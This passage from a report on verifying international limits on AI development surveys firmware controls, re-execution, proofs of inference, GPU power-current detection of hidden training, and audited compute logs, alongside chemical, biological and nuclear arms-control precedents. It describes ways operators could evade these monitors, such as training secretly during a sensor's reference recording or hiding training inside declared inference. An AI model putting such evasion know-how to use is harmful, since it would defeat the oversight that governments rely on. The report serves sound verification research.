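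| Audited workload logs | How a company divides its compute | Record-keeping and auditors | Could start now, but depends heavily on honest records |

Shavit's firmware is a hardware-enabled mechanism, a function built into or attached to a chip that reports or restricts how the chip is used. Some components are already on sale. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes security features in modern processors and some AI chips that let a remote party confirm what software is running. Other mechanisms could restrict a chip, for example by limiting its connections to other chips to make it useless for large training runs. Nvidia once used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards, though mining software eventually bypassed the limit.

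As with location checks, each country would worry about what the other's chips reported. Network taps could avoid some of this problem because both sides could examine the devices before installing them. Some versions would also work with older chips. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of a mechanism that can switch off or restrict chips.

#### Repeating the work

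Proof of learning is a form of re-execution, which means repeating a sample of declared work and comparing the results. Inspectors can check inference the same way, by regenerating some of a model's recorded answers from the same inputs. Repeating 1% of the work adds roughly 1% to the total computation, but the software must behave almost identically each time. Some developers report that making their software repeatable slows it by 5% or less. Requiring exactly the same result on different hardware can slow it far more. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports slowdowns of 58 to 98% for Verde, a system that does this on a single chip.

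Re-execution can confirm that declared work is genuine, but not that it was all the chips did. Inspectors must also add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done. Suppose 10,000 H100s ran for a month at a declared 30% of full speed but could have reached 40%. The difference is about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations a month, which would exceed 10²⁵ in four months. Baker and colleagues therefore list estimating the best achievable speed for a given task as an open research problem.

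#### Proving an answer without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Physicists have explored related methods for verifying nuclear warheads. An AI company could commit to a secret set of weights and then prove that those weights produced a particular answer. An inspector could check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the computation.

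In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. It produces proofs of inference for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one H100 with 24 processor cores can prove about 110 tokens a second, and that checking a proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds. Per chip, proving takes about 72 times as long as running the model normally, and 94 times as long at the heaviest load tested.

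Proving every answer would take too much computing. If a company had to commit to all its answers first and inspectors then picked one in a thousand to be proved, the extra computing would be about 7%. FlashProve is still some way from commercial use. According to *FlashProve-Next*, it proves a simplified, whole-number version of the model, while companies normally use more precise arithmetic. A rival system, *Sable* (2026), does not hide the model and produces proofs 6 to 27 times larger.

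FlashProve uses the proof assistant Lean to prove that its protocol is sound, but does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Even a perfect proof of an answer would show only that the model produced it, so an operator could prove every answer it gave customers and still train another model on different chips.

#### Measuring power

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, looked for undeclared training by measuring the current flowing into a GPU, the type of chip that includes the H100. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while the GPU was idle, training or running inference. The detection program learned only from idle and inference recordings, so it needed no examples of forbidden work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows containing training, including training disguised in five ways. When Kimpson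 alternated training with declared inference, the program detected all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within three seconds.

There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One false alarm is too few to estimate a reliable rate, but the same rate across 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 a day. Inspectors would probably have to look for many chips raising the alarm at once, as would happen during a large training run.

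The method also depends on the operator making an honest reference recording. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the program raised the alarm almost constantly whenever the chip was idle, so the omission was obvious. But if the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the program could learn to treat training as normal and miss it later, with no false alarms on declared work to reveal the problem. Inspectors would need to control the recording or confirm by re-execution what the chip was doing at the time.

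#### Auditing a company's logs

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a different rule, which limits the share of a company's compute used to make AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. The company would log who ran each job, on which chips, for how long and with what model or data. It would convert the hours into a common unit, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals, and the company would describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects it had classed as not improving capabilities.

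These checks could begin without new chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already gives figures for the company's compute use and announces plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure.

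Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the rule being verified. It would hardly obscure a fall from 66% to 20%. At a company with a million H100s, though, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in a month. Logs that accurate could therefore verify a broad shift in compute use, but not a ban on individual runs above 10²⁵ operations.

### Whether to allow only inference

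Some researchers would avoid having to check training by temporarily banning it in monitored data centres and allowing only inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists measures to enforce such a ban. Operators might have to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, so that new weights would be erased before anyone could copy them all out. Inspectors could also recompute a model's outputs to check that almost no hidden data left the building with them. The paper estimates that any one of several such measures would probably make training with current algorithms infeasible, and that finding a way round them would take at least a year. Inspectors would not have to judge whether a transcript was genuine, and the tools for checking inference are more developed than those for checking training. Developers also have their own reason to want these tools, which can reveal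 whether an insider has tampered with a model.

One reason to verify training as well is that inference and training overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, which is inference, and then learns from the best ones. Dean and Larsen also count producing these answers as inference, with a separate category for customer conversations that companies later use for training. Checking that an approved model produced each answer would not reveal what happened to the answer afterwards. A ban on all training would also stop developers from retraining a model to fix a dangerous flaw, whereas Shavit's approach would let governments permit some training runs and forbid others.

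The estimate of a year before workarounds arrive is a guess, and it assumes that AI does not greatly speed up research. McCandlish expects AI to take on more of the work of improving algorithms, which could bring workarounds sooner. Inference-only verification therefore looks better suited to a short pause than to a lasting agreement. Governments could use the pause to develop ways of checking training, but they would need a plan in case those are not ready when it ends.

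## Inspectors' access, secrecy and disputes over compliance

Inspectors need access to data centres to check a training transcript or repeat a sample of a company's work, but companies and governments keep some of their most valuable secrets there. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this kind of conflict between inspection and secrecy is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. For example, an inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned missiles also learns things that would help someone attack it.

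Coe and Vaynman model two states, one that might arm in secret and one that monitors it. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the first state has no reason to cheat secretly if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The temptation to cheat depends on λ, the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, G, the gain from the new weapons, and k, the cost of trying. S is the most the other state can offer as a reward for compliance. A state that cheats loses S if the programme succeeds, because the weapons then become visible, or if it fails and the monitoring state detects the attempt. The probability of detecting a failed attempt is τ. If λ is 0.1, G is 50, k is 1 and S is 20, monitoring must have at least an 11% chance of detecting a failed attempt in each period to deter cheating. If the weapons are worth twice as much, the minimum rises to 39%.

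The model also puts a ceiling on τ, because closer inspection gives the monitoring state more information that it could use in a war or an arms race. Above the ceiling, that state would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. If the monitoring state needs a 39% chance of detecting cheating, but the host is safe only if the chance is 30% or lower, no deal is possible. If inspections revealed nothing the monitoring state could exploit, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the host could allow unlimited inspection.

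Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it, and American officials acknowledged in 1999 that US spies had worked under cover of the UN inspection teams. The obstruction left other governments unsure that Iraq had disarmed, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

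By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, inspections are least risky at a few large civilian sites that hold no other secrets. The biggest AI data centres partly fit this description, since most belong to private companies. But an intelligence agency may also use the same chips, and a model is easier to steal than a missile because anyone who copies its weights has the model.

Daley argues that AI makes the conflict between verification and secrecy self-reinforcing. Daley considers an American-Chinese agreement under which both countries would declare large training runs in advance and a joint secretariat would check chip records. Better AI analysis would help the secretariat detect violations, but would also let it infer more secrets from the same records. The inspected side would then want to share less, which would leave more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement could use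 that doubt to demand more intrusive checks.

This might happen with Kimpson's power sensors. A better program than Kimpson's might infer a model's size or design from the same electrical recording, so a host that was happy to share the recording this year might refuse next year. Daley argues that this effect exists but doesn't measure how strong it is. It should also be weaker where inspectors receive only an agreed yes or no, because even a skilled analyst can learn very little from that answer.

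### Chemical and biological inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives inspectors access to private industry on a large scale. By June 2014 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had conducted over 5,500 inspections in more than 80 countries, according to the American Chemical Society. The OPCW had visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 industrial sites that governments had declared. These routine visits are cooperative, and inspectors mainly check that each declaration is correct.

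Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country, declared or not. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that the OPCW's Executive Council can block one only by a three-quarters majority, or 31 of its 41 members. The host cannot refuse, but it can protect its secrets through "managed access". It may cover equipment, put away papers, log off computers and limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms, which they choose. It must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that anything it keeps hidden is not a violation.

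The host can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country before letting them onto the site. Traces of a nerve agent might well survive that long, but staff could unplug and remove a rack of AI chips in an afternoon. The convention gives the host 12 hours from the inspectors' arrival to start recording vehicles that leave the site. An AI agreement would need faster measures, and inspectors could not tell from a vehicle log that someone had deleted a model.

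No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, although the OPCW completed a trial one in the United States in 2001. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention but never requested one. A government that demands an inspection and finds nothing will be embarrassed, may have exposed an intelligence source, and can expect a challenge in return. The right to demand an inspection may still deter cheating, but an AI agreement should not depend on governments using that right often.

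The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. From 1995, member states negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and factories, and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed.

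American officials said the protocol would not catch cheats and would put company and US biodefence secrets at risk. Both complaints had some basis. A fermenter that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax, and a tiny sample can become a large stock within days, so inspectors cannot track quantities as they do for plutonium. A drug company's microbes and production methods may be its most valuable property. Supporters replied that imperfect inspections would still make cheating harder and riskier.

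Training a very large model is closer to the chemical case, since it needs big, costly sites that a government can declare. But a small group with a few ordinary machines can retrain a finished model to remove its safeguards, which makes retraining closer to the biological case.

### Checking a warhead without seeing it

If a treaty required countries to dismantle warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that each object was a real warhead. Radiation measurements can show this, but they also reveal the design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, compares it with an agreed standard, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and shows the inspector only a green or red light.

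The host and the inspector both have to trust the measuring device. The host worries that it secretly stores the measurements, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show a passing result. One remedy is to build several identical devices and let the inspector choose one at random to use and another to take apart.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, propose a way to avoid recording the secret at all. They compare each warhead with a reference that both sides accept as genuine, such as one that inspectors have picked at random from a deployed missile:

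1. The host secretly loads a grid of neutron detectors with starting counts. At each position, this count is an agreed total minus the number of neutrons a genuine warhead would let through. If the total is 5,000 and a warhead lets through 3,000, the starting count is 2,000.
2. The host prepares one grid for the reference and one for the object under test, and the inspector decides at random which grid goes with which.
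3. A neutron beam passes through each object and adds to the counts already in its grid.
4. The inspector reads the totals. A genuine warhead gives about 5,000 everywhere. An object that lets through 3,600 neutrons gives 5,600, far outside the normal random variation of about 71 (the square root of 5,000).

An inspector who sees a total of 5,000 cannot tell whether the warhead contributed 3,000 or 1,000. The random variation doesn't reveal this either. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for random independent events, and the host draws the starting counts from one too. The sum of the two is also Poisson, with an average of 5,000 however that average is split between them.

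A cheating host could load one grid to suit a fake, but half the time the inspector would put that grid behind the reference, and the totals would come out wrong. The host's chance of avoiding detection through five independent rounds is about 3%. A later experiment tested the idea on metal cubes, but no treaty has used it. The method fails if the reference is itself a dummy, because every matching dummy would then pass.

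### Protecting secrets in AI inspections

Proofs of inference hide a model's weights in a similar way, but need a lot of computing. "Structured transparency" needs less. The parties decide in advance who may learn what and design the system to release nothing else. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The test ran inside a secure enclave (a computing environment that shields data from outsiders) and could run only after both parties had approved it. They also agreed beforehand who would receive the result. The protection added less than 5% to the computing.

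The pilot also had weaknesses that would matter more between governments. Some of Google's proprietary software stayed in the enclave, so the parties could not inspect all the code. Google's services also signed and checked the report confirming what the enclave was running. AVERI, an AI verification institute, knowingly accepted the uninspected code, but China would be unlikely to accept an American company's word on whether the United States was complying.

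In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data centre that rival governments would verify together. Simple, specialised devices in ordinary data centres would supply evidence, and the joint centre would run the checks without exposing the underlying data. It could, for example, repeat a sample of a company's training and report only whether the results matched. Harack and colleagues conclude that governments cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They assume that developers can spread training across many small sites and that militaries will use AI for secret work.

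The joint centre would concentrate many countries' secrets in one place, so a hidden flaw in its chips could expose all of them. Dismantling a random sample of chips would help less than it does with an information barrier, because an H100 has 80 billion transistors. The governments could use older, simpler chips, which would be easier to check but slower.

Governments that cannot wait five years for verification technology could rely more on inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often replace technology that is not ready. For instance, inspectors could count chips and install cameras while engineers work on secure location tracking.

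Inspectors could also limit how much data enters and leaves a group of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and very slow ones to everything else. A group producing 100,000 tokens of text a second, at 4 bytes each, needs to send out only 0.4 megabytes a second. If it were training a model with 400 billion parameters together with other groups, it might have to send 800 gigabytes of updates at a time, which would take 23 days at that speed. Compressing the updates a thousandfold would cut this to about half an hour, so inspectors would have to tighten the limit as methods of distributed training improved.

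This check requires no access to anyone's code, which makes it less threatening than most. But using inspectors instead of technology generally makes Coe and Vaynman's problem worse, because people inside a building can see more than a sensor designed to measure one thing. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments want an agreement badly enough to accept this extra exposure.

### What happens after detection

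The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because a radar further inland could help guide missile defences. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, a use the treaty allowed. It let members of the US Congress visit in 1987, but did not admit the violation until October 1989, after agreeing to dismantle the radar.

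The United States said Russia's 9M729 missile broke the INF Treaty, but the evidence was hard to show. American officials said Russia had tested the missile beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher and over shorter distances from a mobile one, so that each set of tests could look legal on its own. The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly in 2014, but withheld details to protect its intelligence sources. Russia at first denied that any such missile existed. After American officials named it in 2017, Russia said the missile's range was only 480 km.

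In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers a launch canister for its 9M729 missile, but they could not tell the missile's range from the canister. Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had ended in 2001. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, which freed both countries to build the missiles it had banned. Ukrainian officials told Reuters in 2025 that Russia had fired 9M729s at Ukraine, one of them from more than 1,200 km away.

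Each dispute lasted about six years. A response that slow might come long after an illegally trained model had been useful. The violation would also be harder to remedy, because no government could easily prove that it had deleted every copy of a model, whereas the Soviet Union could demolish a radar in full view of satellites. Daley's agreement would therefore define in advance what counts as a serious breach and how the other side may respond.

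### An "IAEA for AI"

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested an AI equivalent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission regulates nuclear power plants only in the United States, so it offers little guidance on disputes between governments.

The IAEA has no power to punish a country. Its inspectors report to a board of 35 governments, which can refer a violation to the UN Security Council. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a response there. The board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement in 1993, but North Korea went on to test its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

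At the OPCW, too, staff establish the facts and the Executive Council judges them, normally by a two-thirds majority. But Trapp notes that the convention is vague about how far individual governments may reach their own verdicts. In Trapp's view, the system worked well until the use of chemical weapons in Syria's civil war split members along geopolitical lines. In 2020, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* calls this the first time the organisation's staff had formally charged a member with using chemical weapons. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021.

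An AI agency modeled on the IAEA could help the United States and China establish facts about each other's compliance, and it could inspect countries with smaller AI industries. It could not do much to punish either the United States or China, since both have vetoes on the UN Security Council. If one cheated, the other would have to decide what it was willing to do about it, as the United States did when it concluded that Russia's 9M729 missile violated the INF Treaty.

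### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Researchers often compare AI with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI is a general-purpose technology and differs too fundamentally from nuclear technology for such lessons to guide policy. But *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that most technology has both civilian and military uses. Verification depends more on how easily inspectors can tell those uses apart, and how many unrelated secrets they would see in doing so.

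Governments own nuclear missiles, but private companies develop most advanced AI, so governments would have to legally require those companies to admit foreign inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that governments can require this of private industry, at least where a typical inspection does not threaten a company's main asset.

Definitions in AI also go out of date faster than those based on fixed properties, such as a missile's length. A compute threshold can become obsolete in a few years. The chemical convention partly avoids this problem by banning any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, even a new one. Members can also update its lists of chemicals, though the pace of these updates would be slow for AI. They added the Novichok nerve agents in 2019, about twenty months after an attack with one in Salisbury, England.

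Daley's most serious doubt is whether the leading country would want an agreement at all. The Cold War treaties rested partly on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. If the first country to build a sufficiently advanced AI would gain a lasting advantage, the leader would have little reason to accept limits or give its rival warning. Better inspections would not solve this, because the leader would reject limits even if it were sure its rival would comply. Monitoring is more attractive when neither side is confident that it can turn a small lead into a permanent one.

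Baker is more hopeful about verification itself, at least for training on large numbers of specialised chips. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, each foreseeable difficulty would be no worse than one that nuclear treaties have managed. For example, data-centre locations may be secret, but the United States and the Soviet Union disclosed the locations of their secret missile bases to each other. The preparation involves developing secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and starting with a limited inspection system that governments can quickly expand, since the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones.

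Baker's comparison is a good answer to people who think AI verification is uniquely hopeless. But it takes the difficulties one at a time, and Daley's point is that solving one can worsen another. A history of successful inspections also doesn't show that the leader in AI would want a treaty. It does support preparing now, since inspection methods take years to develop and political opportunities can be brief. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (Amodo, 2026).

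### Steps that need no treaty

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in decisions to launch nuclear weapons (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). Neither country can check whether the other keeps this promise, but it set a shared expectation without requiring either to open a missile base to inspectors.

Notifications can do more, because they give the other side something to compare with its own intelligence. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the September 2026 US-China summit in Washington produced no formal AI agreement. However, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and planned an AI dialogue for November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). As of mid-November, public statements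 had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Without those details, an official who receives a warning might not know whom to contact.

Experts can start working on verification before their governments are ready. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismic stations near the main Soviet nuclear test site. Panda and McKeon propose an expert exchange on verification for AI, arguing that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political.

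In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear test in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. This helped settle a long argument about how to verify a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests, which both countries ratified in 1990. A similar experiment for AI could use a model whose weights are already public, so neither side would risk revealing secrets. American and Chinese engineers could train it together in a neutral data centre, while a team from each country tried to hide extra training from the other's sensors.
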